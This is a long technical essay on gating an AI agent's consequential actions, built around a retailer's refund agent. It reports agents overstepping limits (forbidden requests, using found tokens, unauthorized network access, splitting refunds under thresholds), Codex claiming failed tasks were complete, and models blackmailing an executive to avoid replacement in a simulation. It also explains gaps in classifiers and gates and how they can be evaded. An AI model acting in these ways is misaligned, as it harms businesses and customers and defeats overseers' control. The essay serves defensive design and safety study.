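1. Programs can't tamper with it.
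2. It runs on every access, without exception.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls the second requirement *complete mediation*. It also warns against reusing the result of an earlier check after someone's authority has changed. Lapsing allowances address this problem.

To meet this requirement, the retailer should put its check in front of everything that moves money. If it checks only the refund tool, an agent that can also issue store credit or discount codes can use those to give a customer 4,000 dollars. The designers therefore have to list the effects they care about, then find every tool that can produce them.

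The gate must also hold the credentials. If the agent has the password for the payment company, it can pay without going through the gate. In the design by Bhadane and colleagues, a separate connector holds the credentials and calls the payment company only after it has obtained a current allowance. A hijacked agent can then propose any payment but can't make one itself. This works only if the agent can't find credentials elsewhere, so the retailer should also remove old passwords from any files the agent can read.

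To prevent tampering, the gate should run under a different account from the agent's, preferably on a different machine. An agent that can restart the gate or replace its program can switch it off. Davidovich and colleagues enforced their restrictions through the operating system. Every program an agent started inherited them, so the agent couldn't escape the restrictions by launching another program.

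A reviewing model can't meet Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can test a large language model completely. A designer can still use one if a short, ordinary program controls the credentials and releases a payment only when it has a valid verdict. People can test that program thoroughly to confirm that no payment runs without a verdict, though the model's verdict may still be wrong.

Agents that delegate work to other agents create another gap. In Claude Code, a helper agent receives the main agent's instructions where a user's message would appear. A task that the user never requested would therefore look authorized in a review of only the helper's session. Anthropic's classifier reviews the task when the main agent delegates it, when it can still compare the task with the user's messages. It also reviews the helper's actions when the helper returns its results, and adds a warning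 for the main agent if something looks wrong.

### A written rule compared with a gate

Many teams put an agent's limits in an instruction file that it reads at the start. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared such a file with an enforced gate. The study tested four coding agents, three of them in situations that encouraged crossing a boundary. In one situation, an approved service rejected the agent's request, but an older route marked "do not use" in the documentation would have completed the task. In others, a destructive shortcut was available, or planted text included an instruction to send the agent's access token somewhere.

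A filter with no model in it stood between the agents and the service and blocked any request on a fixed list. The agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, three without the rules file and two with it. The filter blocked all 11 of these requests.

A correctly written list should block 11 out of 11, so how often the agents tried is more informative. All five attempts came from OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, which accounted for only 30 of the 90 steps. Claude Code and Codex made no attempts in their 60 steps, although that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. A company that has tested one agent shouldn't assume that another will behave the same way.

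Because of a script error, Dhuri ran the rules file only behind the gate in these tests, so the study can't show how much the file would achieve without a gate. With no gate and a file that contained no relevant rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The service itself refused the requests in three of those runs.

There is some evidence that the file changed OpenCode's behaviour. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. In the five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt to use one. In Lim and Neo's larger test of locked files, the written rule similarly prevented most violations but not all.

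A written rule can also have side effects. Dhuri's file told agents to make certain requests safe to repeat, and Codex applied the rule more widely than the tasks required. Its average score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores barely changed. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the task was complete when it had failed more than half of the hidden tests.

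It still makes sense to use both a written rule and a gate. A clear rule takes little effort to write and reduces the number of attempts, and the gate stops the rest. The gate's refusal message should also explain that the limit is deliberate and name the person who can approve an exception. Otherwise, an agent may treat the refusal as a fault to repair, as most of Lim and Neo's agents did with the locked file.

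### Splitting an action below the threshold

The retailer's rules allow refunds of up to 1,000 dollars without review. An agent settling the complaint about the table could issue four refunds of 1,000 dollars each. The overpayment rule wouldn't stop it, because the total equals what the customer paid. The agent might split the refund without intending to avoid the manager, for example because the payment tool returned the error "maximum 1,000 dollars".

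The remedy is to apply the limit to a running total. Let *S* be the amount that the agent has already refunded on the order without review, *a* the new refund and *T* the threshold. The check should escalate if

*S* + *a* > *T*.

If *T* is 1,000 dollars, the first payment of 1,000 dollars goes through and the check refers the second to the manager. No matter how the agent splits the money, no more than 1,000 dollars can be paid on that order without review.

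The retailer needs more than one total, because a customer with several orders can get around a total for each order, and a fraudster with several accounts can get around a total for each customer. Suppose it also limits each customer to 1,000 dollars in 30 days and the agent to 10,000 dollars in a day.

| Pattern | Paid if the check judges each refund alone | Total that triggers the hold | Paid before the hold |
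|---|---|---|---|
| Four refunds of $1,000 on one order | $4,000 | Order | $1,000 |
| One customer claims $900 on each of four orders in a month | $3,600 | Customer | $900 |
| 40 accounts claim $900 each in a day | $36,000 | Agent | Up to $9,900 |

In the last case, the 12th claim would trigger the hold if the agent had paid no other refunds that day, and the fifth would if it had already paid 6,000 dollars in ordinary refunds. In general, someone with *k* accounts can take up to *k* × *T* before the customer totals stop them, so it is better to keep totals by something that is hard to get more of. A delivery address or a bank card is harder to replace than an email address.

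A total for one session would be a weak safeguard for refunds, because the customer can start a new conversation the next day. The gate should store refund totals outside the session and keep them for as long as the limit applies. Session totals suit a coding agent better, since it usually works on a task in one session.

The gate should also process refunds that count toward the same total one at a time, and add each amount to the total as soon as it allows the payment. If it waits for the payment company to confirm each refund, two refunds proposed in the same second will both pass, because each is compared with the old total.

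Running totals create more work for reviewers. An honest customer who returns three faulty lamps at 400 dollars each will exceed the customer limit with the third. The retailer can use last year's refunds to count how many honest customers each possible limit would have affected. When a total triggers an escalation, the manager should see every refund that contributed to it, since the last one may look ordinary.

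Totals work only if the harm adds up across actions. They wouldn't have caught the leak of raw invoices in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, because the harm came from combining two different actions. Anthropic's classifier handles some of these cases by judging a chain of commands as a single action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does.

### Repeating, persuading and changing the rules

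If the reviewer is inconsistent, an agent may get a denied action allowed by repeating the request. Claude Code's classifier was inconsistent when Yang and colleagues submitted the same actions to it several times. The gate can prevent this by storing each denial with the action and the facts behind it. If neither the action nor the facts have changed, the gate returns the stored denial without consulting the reviewer again.

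An agent can respond to a denial by sending slightly different requests, so the system needs a limit on denials. The limit should cover all attempts to achieve the same result, such as refunds of any amount on order 61144. It should count the agent's decisions, not every error that follows from them. In Davidovich and colleagues' tests, runs that hit the network restriction recorded an average of 10.5 blocked connections. Some of these may have been automatic retries by a single download program, so a limit of three blocked connections could stop an agent that had made only one mistake.

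Persuasion is a risk because an agent can usually give a plausible reason for its actions. It may mistakenly write that the user "implicitly approved" an action. This is one reason Claude Code's classifier doesn't read the agent's messages. When Anthropic tried including them, along with the results of commands, the classifier became worse at judging overeager actions. The classifier had the fewest misses when Anthropic also removed the user's messages and left only tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

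The same approach only partly works for a human reviewer, who needs to know about any doubts the agent has. The retailer could show the manager the order and photographs first, then reveal the agent's recommendation after the manager records an initial opinion. This would take longer, so it may be worth doing only for large refunds.

The rules also need protection from the agent. Claude Code's default policy tells the classifier to block an agent from changing its own permission settings or disabling logs. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, an engineer owns the list of actions that must pass through the gate, and the agent can't remove any of them.

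Designers can easily forget to protect the facts that the rules depend on. The retailer's rule for routine refunds requires the order to have arrived in the past 60 days. If the agent can edit delivery dates in the order database, it can turn an escalation into an allow without changing the rule. The no-photographs rule has the same weakness if the agent can mark photographs as received. The gate should read such facts from systems that the agent can't write to, or escalate when the agent has recently changed one of them.

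### Rewarding an agent for escalating

Training may explain part of the problem. Lim and Neo cite a report in which Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, speculates that the model's "excessive proactiveness" comes from training on long tasks. None of the studies above tested this explanation, but a simple calculation shows how training could have that effect.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a finished task and nothing for an unfinished one. When it escalates an action, the reviewer approves 80% of the time, and the developers deduct 0.1 points for the interruption. Escalating therefore earns 0.7 points on average. A workaround that succeeds 90% of the time earns 0.9, so training will favour it. Even without the deduction, escalating would earn only 0.8.

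The developers could penalize workarounds, but they have to detect them first. If they detect a share *d* and deduct *P* points each time, escalating earns more only if

0.7 > 0.9 − *dP*, or *dP* > 0.2.

If the developers catch one workaround in ten, the penalty must be more than 2 points, twice the reward for finishing. A large penalty could also teach the agent to hide its workarounds, since the developers can penalize only those they discover.

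Developers could also give full credit for a correct escalation, whether or not the reviewer approves the action. Escalating would then earn 0.9 points after the deduction, the same as the workaround, so even a small penalty for workarounds would make escalating the better choice. Developers shouldn't give this credit for every escalation, or the agent will learn to refer routine work. They could follow the training that Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues used for questions, which rewarded relevant ones and penalized irrelevant ones.

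A company can create the same bad incentive without training a model. If the retailer compares versions of its agent by the share of complaints they settle without a human, it will tend to choose the version that escalates least. The retailer should count a correct escalation as a success and review a sample of complaints that the agent closed without proposing a refund. Those reviews are also the main defence against an agent that avoids the check by proposing no action, because the gate only checks proposed actions.

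Giving the agent an acceptable way to raise a problem may also reduce harmful behaviour. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested this in a simulation that Anthropic researchers had designed. In it, an agent that manages a company's email learns that the company plans to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive.

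Gomez ran the scenario with ten models and 66,600 samples in total. Without any countermeasure, the models chose blackmail in 38.73% of samples on average. The rate fell to 1.21% when Gomez gave them an escalation channel that was run by someone outside the agent's chain of command and guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Adding a compliance bulletin to the agent's inbox lowered the rate further, to 0.85%.

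The effect is large, but it comes from one artificial scenario and from models available in 2025. The promise of a pause may have mattered, because it let the agent delay its replacement without blackmail. An ordinary refund hold offers no such benefit. The agent also had to choose to use the channel, so the result supports offering a channel alongside a gate, which works whether or not the agent cooperates.

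### AULA, a proposal in which the gate issues every verdict

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, combine several of these defences in their proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Its main purpose is legal. It would register each agent and link it to a person or company responsible for what the agent does.

The gate in AULA is called the *legal interlock*. It checks each consequential action against written clauses that the responsible company and any other parties have agreed to in advance, and it has no authority beyond those clauses. It can return one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate or forward. It escalates if the clauses can't settle the matter or if one of them requires a person to decide. *Forward* passes the decision to another control system, such as one that two companies have chosen in a contract.

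A learned model can take part in the check, but only to make it stricter. It may deny an action, escalate it or require another approval, but it can never turn a denial into an allow. If an agent gets this model to classify a forbidden payment as harmless, the payment still doesn't run. The retailer's rule that an agent's confidence can't cancel an escalation follows the same principle.

AULA also addresses splitting among several agents. If the refund agent creates ten helpers, each with its own limit of 1,000 dollars, they could pay out 10,000 dollars unless they also share a limit. AULA sets limits for the whole group, including one on how many cases the group may escalate. A helper's permissions can't exceed those of the agent that created it. An agent also can't approve escalations from its own helpers, because the group would then be checking itself.

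For actions that need several approvals, AULA can divide the credential into shares. Each gate contributes its share only if it reaches its own allow verdict, and the action runs only when enough shares are combined. For the 3,000-dollar refund by bank transfer, the support department's gate could hold one share and the fraud team's gate another. Neither department's system could then send the money alone, even if an attacker controlled it.

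Blycha and colleagues describe the interlock as a plug-in on the agent's side, and elsewhere as a separate component that can be placed beyond the agent's reach. Anderson's requirement of protection against tampering makes that separation essential rather than optional. Some clauses also depend on a designated model's judgement of what a text means. If that model misreads the text, the interlock can apply its clauses perfectly and still allow a harmful action.

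Nobody has yet measured how well AULA works. Blycha and colleagues cite tests in which a layer of fixed rules around language models improved the models' answers to government enquiries, but those tests covered single answers and did not include agents. They plan to run simulations, and their remaining work includes a formal specification and a threat model.

### Actions that the gate never sees

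Every defence that relies on a gate fails if the action bypasses the gate. Bhadane and colleagues exclude such cases from their system's guarantees because "No layer can intervene on what it never sees." Their examples include a direct change to a database and a payment through a system not connected to the gate. They recommend listing every program that can change records, and either putting each one behind the gate or openly declaring it ungoverned. Emergency access for administrators should leave a log entry.

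Some gaps result from deliberate exemptions. Claude Code doesn't review most edits within the project folder, so 51 out-of-bounds actions escaped the classifier in Ji and colleagues' test. Other gaps are harder to recognize because the action doesn't look consequential. The retailer's rules let the agent write to customers freely, so it could promise a 4,000-dollar refund in an email without calling the refund tool. The company might have to honour it. Blycha and colleagues point to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The gate could escalate messages that promise money, but it would need a model to recognize them.

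A limit may also exist only in the agent's instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Testing the connection before each run would have revealed the error. Davidovich and colleagues ran such tests before every trial and discarded the trial if any restriction failed.

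Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Cutting off access is the surest way to close a route, but a company can't do this if its agent needs the web.

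When a gate has missed an action, only a later search can find it. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but had been left out of the search. Anthropic then ran an automatic scan of about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it selected more closely, and found no other incident as serious. For refunds, the retailer's nightly comparison with the payment company's statement is already a search of this kind.

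## Keeping approved exceptions from becoming routine

People can weaken a check without any help from the agent, by approving the same exception until nobody looks at it. The retailer's fraud team might keep getting requests to approve refunds by bank transfer for customers whose cards have expired. The team approves the first 30 and hears of no fraud, so someone proposes a *standing approval*, a rule that lets a class of future actions run without another review. This would save time and may be right, but 30 clean cases are weak evidence because, at 95% confidence, they are compatible with a fraud rate of nearly 10%.

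Software teams and safety engineers were managing exceptions long before AI agents existed. They have developed several ways to record and limit them, and some of these methods have failed badly.

### Exceptions in software

Sentinel is a system for checking changes to a company's computing infrastructure against written policies. HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* explains that each policy simply passes or fails, and that a separate setting determines what a failure does:

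- *Advisory:* the change goes ahead, with a warning or a log entry. This is the default.
- *Soft mandatory:* the change stops unless someone overrides the failure.
- *Hard mandatory:* the change stops, and the only way around the policy is to remove it.

Of the three levels, soft mandatory is the closest to an escalate verdict. In HashiCorp's cloud service for managing infrastructure, only users with a specific permission can override a soft mandatory policy. This establishes who made the exception, but not whether they had a good reason. Each override applies to only one run, but the levels don't limit how often the same person can override the same policy.

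Nobody can override a policy that can't run because of a fault, such as a syntax error, even at the soft mandatory level, according to HashiCorp's *Sentinel Policy Check is hard failed on Soft mandatory Policies*. This makes sense, because a policy that crashed, unlike one that ran and failed, gives a person no finding to review before overriding it.

Keeping the enforcement level separate from the policy lets a team try out a new policy as a warning before enforcing it. It also lets an operator turn a strict policy into a warning without changing its text, so an audit record should include the level in force as well as the policy version.

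MISRA, a consortium of manufacturers, suppliers and engineering consultancies, asks for much more paperwork. It publishes guidelines for writing critical software in C and C++. Under MISRA (2020), developers may never break a *mandatory* guideline, and they may break a *required* one only with a written *deviation*. They should follow *advisory* guidelines as far as is practical, but they don't need a deviation to break one.

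MISRA still requires anyone who claims to comply with its 2023 guidelines to follow a formal process for deviations. The record of a deviation must name the guideline, describe the circumstances in which breaking it is acceptable, give the reason and background, and set out the precautions. The team must also be able to find every place in the code that relies on the deviation. A designated technical authority must approve it, and may not do so merely for the developer's convenience or when a reasonable alternative would avoid the problem.

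Most deviations repeat a few familiar cases, so MISRA also allows *deviation permits*, which describe a use case that somebody has already assessed. A developer can refer to the permit instead of repeating the full argument, but still has to file a deviation record. This is a useful compromise between one-time and standing approval, because the team reuses the reasoning while every use stays visible.

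MISRA lets a project make guidelines stricter but never lets it downgrade a required guideline to an advisory one. In MISRA's experience, there is a compelling case for deviating from only a few required guidelines, so a project can treat many of the others as mandatory. The weak point is that MISRA's list of what a deviation record should include doesn't include an expiry date, so a deviation written for a fault in one compiler could stay in force after that compiler is no longer used.

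Code hosting services such as GitHub let a team require a set number of reviewers to approve a change before anyone can merge it into the main branch. The team can also keep a *bypass list* of people, groups or programs that may skip this requirement. Each bypass covers one change, but those on the list stay there until someone removes them. An engineer added during an outage in March may still be on it in December. Automated accounts on the list need particular care, since an agent using one can skip the review too.

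Emergency access, often called *break-glass* access, lets someone act first and have the action reviewed afterwards. An engineer who has to repair a live database at 3 a.m. gets the necessary rights at once. In a well-run scheme, the system alerts other staff, records what the engineer does and withdraws the rights after a few hours, and someone else reviews the record the next day. This suits cases in which waiting would probably do more harm than a wrong action. If nobody reviews the records, however, emergency access becomes the easiest way around the normal check.

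| Exception | Who can make it | What the record should show | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, soft mandatory | Users with override permission | Who overrode which policy | After one run |
| Sentinel, hard mandatory | Whoever can remove the policy | The change to the policy settings | When someone restores the policy |
| MISRA, required guideline | A designated technical authority | The reason, the precautions and every location | No set date |
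| Protected branch | Anyone on the bypass list | Who merged what without review | After one change, though the place on the list remains |
| Emergency access | Staff on call | The reason and every action taken | After a few hours, followed by a review |

### Whether more approval makes changes safer

DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019), from a research programme at Google Cloud, gives some reason to doubt that adding another approver after something goes wrong, as companies often do, helps. Respondents whose organizations required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant software changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the group with the worst software delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Its data also supported the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, which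 is associated with more failures.

DORA recommends that a colleague on the same team review each change, and that the system record both the author and the approver. Automatic limits can still block an approved change, for example if it raises computing costs above a set amount. DORA also found that respondents who understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the best-performing group.

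This is survey evidence, so it can't establish that formal approval causes poor performance. Organizations with unreliable software may add approvals in response to failures. DORA also counts slow delivery as low performance, and waiting for a board slows delivery, so some of the link is built into the measure. Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle say the report as a whole draws on six years of data from over 31,000 professionals, but DORA first measured light and heavy approval only that year.

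The finding supports sending an agent's escalated actions to someone who knows the work, such as the support manager, rather than to a distant committee. It is weaker evidence about whether to review refunds at all, because programmers can test a code change automatically and often undo it, while a retailer can't test whether a customer is honest.

### The launch constraint before Challenger

The Space Shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, and each joint had two rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in, the second as a backup. In June 1985, engineers examined a booster from an April flight and found that the first ring in its nozzle joint had never sealed, so hot gas had reached the second ring and eroded it. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded by imposing a *launch constraint*. The Presidential Commission on the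 Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, traced what happened to that constraint.

Under Marshall's written definition, a constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it wouldn't occur on the coming flight. Mulloy told the Commission that he understood a constraint to mean something weaker, that his team had to present the latest data at the review before each flight and show that the damage was still within past experience.

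Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. After five of them, inspectors found erosion or signs of hot gas in the nozzle joints. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette, because people lowered their standards after they "got away with it last time". Six flights without a loss were weak reassurance, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a risk of loss as high as 39% per flight.

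NASA's main remedy was to test the nozzle joint for leaks at a higher pressure, to make sure that the first ring could seal. This precaution helped justify the waivers, but it probably made the erosion more common, because the test air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. The share of flights with nozzle ring problems rose from 12% at the lowest test pressure to 56% when NASA doubled the pressure, and to 88% when NASA doubled it again.

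The people who approved the launches never had to agree to the waivers. NASA's rules required project managers to report constraints to the next level of management, but the Commission found that the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. According to testimony to the Commission, a handwritten note on the problem report read "constraint can be lifted by project manager". The project manager could therefore impose the constraint, judge the evidence and waive the constraint.

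In December 1985, staff at Marshall asked for long-standing problems to be closed. Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended closing this one, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, Thiokol's Brian Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the recommendation, but the staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem as closed anyway on January 23, 1986. Challenger launched five days later with no open constraint in the system and no record of a waiver, and all seven people on board died.

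The waivers didn't directly cause the accident. The joint that failed connected two sections of the booster and had no constraint on it, and Thiokol's managers had also overruled their engineers' warnings about the cold before the launch. But a constraint that worked as Marshall had defined it would have kept Challenger on the ground until engineers had dealt with the nozzle joint.

The case is also a warning against relying on expiry dates alone. Each waiver lapsed after one flight, so NASA had to decide again each time, but the same manager made the decision with much the same reasoning.

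### The open hazards in the Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, a structured argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an independent inquiry, examined why the safety case hadn't prevented the loss.

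Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The risk of fire around a hot-air duct had both labels, and nobody had assessed it properly. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave the Ministry of Defence's project team and its adviser, QinetiQ, the misleading impression that the work was complete and ready for signature. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, recounts that the officer who signed it off had failed to check it carefully.

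Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades. In November 2004, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that this should have been a "wake up call".

The word "open" was accurate, since BAE hadn't settled those hazards. But the customer could still sign off the safety case and fly the aircraft as if BAE had closed every hazard.

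Any status between yes and no therefore needs an owner, a deadline and a consequence. The owner has to resolve it by the deadline, or the consequence applies automatically. For an open hazard, the consequence might be that the aircraft can't fly with the affected system switched on. Challenger's constraint had an owner, and each flight served as a deadline, but the owner could waive the consequence without anyone else's approval. According to a 2009 statement by Haddon-Cave, the British government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new structure of "Duty Holders", who are named people personally responsible for safety.

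A rule for escalating refunds can name the manager, set a time limit and deny the refund when nobody answers. Standing approvals often have no named person, time limit or default denial.

### Standing approvals for coding agents

In Claude Code, a user who is tired of approving shell commands can write a rule that allows them automatically. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow every command that starts a general-purpose interpreter, such as Python. About half of the users who wrote a rule therefore wrote a very broad one, or almost all of them if these percentages are shares of all active users.

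A user who writes a rule for Python is thinking of the script on the screen, but the rule also covers every script the agent writes later.

Users can also switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about one percentage point a week.

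The pattern occurs in more than one product. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

These figures show how many people have given up on individual approvals, but they don't measure how much harm resulted. Some users probably work in a disposable environment where a broad rule is reasonable, and some rules may never be used. Still, constant prompts gave users a clear incentive to write broad rules. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that the prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks altogether.

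The broad rules that auto mode suspends stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A company that adopts auto mode should therefore delete these rules. Otherwise, an engineer who returns to manual approval for a delicate job, expecting closer control, may find that most commands run without a prompt.

The "don't ask again" button also lets users make a permanent decision at a bad time, when they are in the middle of other work and want the prompt to go away. A better button would allow the same command for the rest of the session and send any request for a longer exception to whoever maintains the rules.

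### Turning repeated approvals into a rule

The fraud team has approved a run of similar exceptions, and somebody should ask why they keep occurring. The best response may be to remove the cause. If customers could add a new card to their account and the retailer could verify it, far fewer would need a bank transfer. The rule may also be too strict, or the reviewers may have grown tired and stopped looking closely. Planting a few false claims would help distinguish between these last two explanations.

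If the rule seems too strict, the retailer needs enough evidence before relaxing it. The highest acceptable share of false claims is *L*/*H*, the earlier threshold for a perfect reviewer, which here is 2 dollars divided by the size of the refund. The table shows how many refunds the retailer would have to review, and find all genuine, to be 95% confident that the share of false claims is below that limit.

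| Largest refund covered | Highest acceptable share of false claims | Genuine refunds needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | About 150 |
| $300 | 0.67% | About 450 |
| $1,000 | 0.2% | About 1,500 |

A narrow exception limits the possible loss and needs much less evidence. The retailer should count only refunds that are old enough for fraud to have come to light, because if a thief has taken over a customer's account, the real customer may not complain for weeks.

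A standing approval based on 160 genuine refunds might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Refunds of up to $100 by bank transfer, if the customer's card has expired and the bank confirms that the account is in the customer's name |
| Totals | $100 per customer in 30 days, and $1,000 a day for all customers |
| Owner | Head of the fraud team |
| Evidence | 160 reviewed refunds, each at least 60 days old, none false |
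| Continued checks | The fraud team still reviews one refund in ten, chosen at random |
| Suspension | Two false claims among the last 100 refunds, or a request from anyone on the fraud team |
| Expiry | March 1, 2027, after which the fraud team reviews every bank transfer again |

Adding this exception as a new allow rule would have no effect, because the stricter bank-transfer rule would still match. The retailer has to write the exception and its expiry date into the conditions of the bank-transfer rule. Anyone who reads that rule will then see the exception, and the old behaviour will return automatically on March 1.

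When the retailer tests the new version on last year's refunds, it should look for known frauds that the exception would have allowed. It should also try cases just outside the limits, such as a refund of 101 dollars or a second transfer to the same account under another customer's name. That transfer would pass the check on the customer's total, so the designers might also keep a total for each bank account.

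The random reviews matter because a standing approval removes the people who used to notice problems. Without the reviews, the number of known false claims could fall only because nobody was looking for them, and the exception would seem safer the longer it lasted. The check should hold each selected refund until someone has reviewed it, and the agent shouldn't be able to predict which refunds the check will select.

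Expiry dates also keep the list of standing approvals short enough to read. If a company adds two a week and each lasts 13 weeks, it will have about 26 in force at any time. If they never expire, it will have 104 after a year. Many will be for projects that have ended, and the people who understood them may have left.

Someone other than the original approver should decide whether to renew an exception, using evidence gathered since the last decision. That person should see how often the agent used the exception, what the random reviews found and how many times the retailer has renewed it. An unused exception can lapse. After two renewals, the retailer should either make the exception a permanent rule, tested like any other, or let it end. Staff shouldn't be able to close it just because it has been on the list for a long time.

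### Tightening quickly and relaxing slowly

A company can suspend an exception on less evidence than it needs to create one. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a rule for adjusting how much oversight an agent's actions receive. The agent may act alone, prepare an action for a person to confirm, or wait for a person's authorization. A single failed check immediately moves a class of actions one step toward more oversight. The class moves back only if the share of passed checks stays above a threshold for a set number of consecutive evaluation periods.

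Zagarella's reason is that missing a dangerous action usually costs much more than some extra reviewing. For the bank transfers, mistakenly suspending the exception for a month would add about 270 reviews at ten refunds a day, which would cost 540 dollars. Leaving it in place while a gang exploited it could cost 1,000 dollars a day, even with the daily limit.

Suspending an exception after every failure suits severe harms, such as the deletion of a live database, but is too strict for small refunds. If 1% of claims were false, automatic payment would still be worthwhile at 100 dollars, but a false claim would appear about every ten days, so the exception would hardly ever be in force. The example above therefore suspends the exception after two false claims in 100. Zagarella likewise advises matching the waiting period to the severity of the consequences, because a long wait slows recovery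 from a false alarm.

Attackers can also exploit slow relaxation. Someone who can add false passes to the record could get the agent more freedom than its real results justify, so Zagarella requires the system to verify the record before counting any result. A patient fraudster could do something similar without altering the record, by making many small honest claims before a large false one. The 100-dollar limit protects against this better than any waiting period, because good behaviour on small refunds never raises it. The proposal is one person's draft for internet standards work, and it includes no trial of the method.

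A team that keeps approving its coding agent's test command can allow that exact command in one project for a month, rather than every Python command in every project. The rule should stop applying if the test script changes, since the team approved what the old script did. If the agent uses the command for anything other than running tests, anyone on the team should be able to withdraw the permission immediately, but restoring it should require agreement from the rule's owner and a second person.

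## Testing the check and arguing that it is safe enough

Before the agent pays its first refund, somebody at the retailer has to decide that the rules, the gate, the reviewers and the log are together safe enough. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power support such decisions with a *safety case*. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define it as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It has four kinds of parts:

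- A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "managers refuse at least 90% of the false claims they review".
- *Evidence* is a test result or other record that bears on the claim, such as the managers' answers to 40 planted claims.
- An *argument* connects the two. Here it would be that the planted claims are about as hard to spot as real ones.
- A *defeater* is a stated reason why the argument might fail. The planted photographs may look faked in a way that real ones don't.

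Writing defeaters down gives other people something definite to investigate. It doesn't settle them, as the open hazards in the Nimrod's safety case showed.

### A safety case for the refund agent

The top claim must be precise enough that it could turn out false. The retailer might claim that version 3.2 of the agent, under version 14 of the policy, will pay less than 20,000 dollars in harmful refunds from January through March 2027. A refund is harmful if the claim is false, the amount is too high or the money goes to the wrong person. The top claim needs version numbers because, as Lee and colleagues point out, an outside supplier can update the language model inside a product without the owner's control, and tests of the old model may not apply to the new one.

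Suppose the retailer expects the agent to propose harmful refunds worth 100,000 dollars in those three months. The claim then holds if no more than 20% of them, by value, go through. Value is the right measure because one false refund request for the dining table costs as much as 100 false requests for 40-dollar lamps.

A harmful refund can go through in four ways. It can bypass the check, the check can allow it, a reviewer can approve it, or the facts can change after a sound approval. The case therefore needs a sub-claim to rule out each one. It also needs a fifth sub-claim that the record is complete, because otherwise the retailer can't measure the other four.

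| Sub-claim | Test | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The check sees every consequential action | Try to give a customer money through every tool and password the agent can reach, and compare the log with the payment company's statement | The agent promises money in an email, which appears on no statement |
| The check flags the harmful ones | Submit known frauds and newly written false claims, mixed with honest ones | Fraudsters invent a method that nobody put in the test |
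| Reviewers refuse them | Plant false claims in the managers' queue | Planted claims are easier to spot than real ones |
| Approvals still hold when the system uses them | In a test copy, change each listed fact between approval and payment | A fact that matters isn't on the list, or reaches the system late |
| The record is complete | Give an auditor a random sample of payments and ask who approved each one, and on what facts | The log faithfully preserves a wrong delivery date |

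To test the record, the retailer could borrow an idea from *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that scores whether the stored evidence about a decision is enough to answer a governance question. The benchmark also deliberately degrades the evidence and measures overclaiming, which means claiming more than the evidence supports. The retailer could likewise delete the "reason" field from some records and see whether the auditor notices the gap or guesses the reason.

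### How much harm gets through

Let *e* be the share of harmful actions that the check escalates, and *r* the share of those that the reviewers refuse. If the check allows everything else, the share of harmful actions that still run is

1 − *er*.

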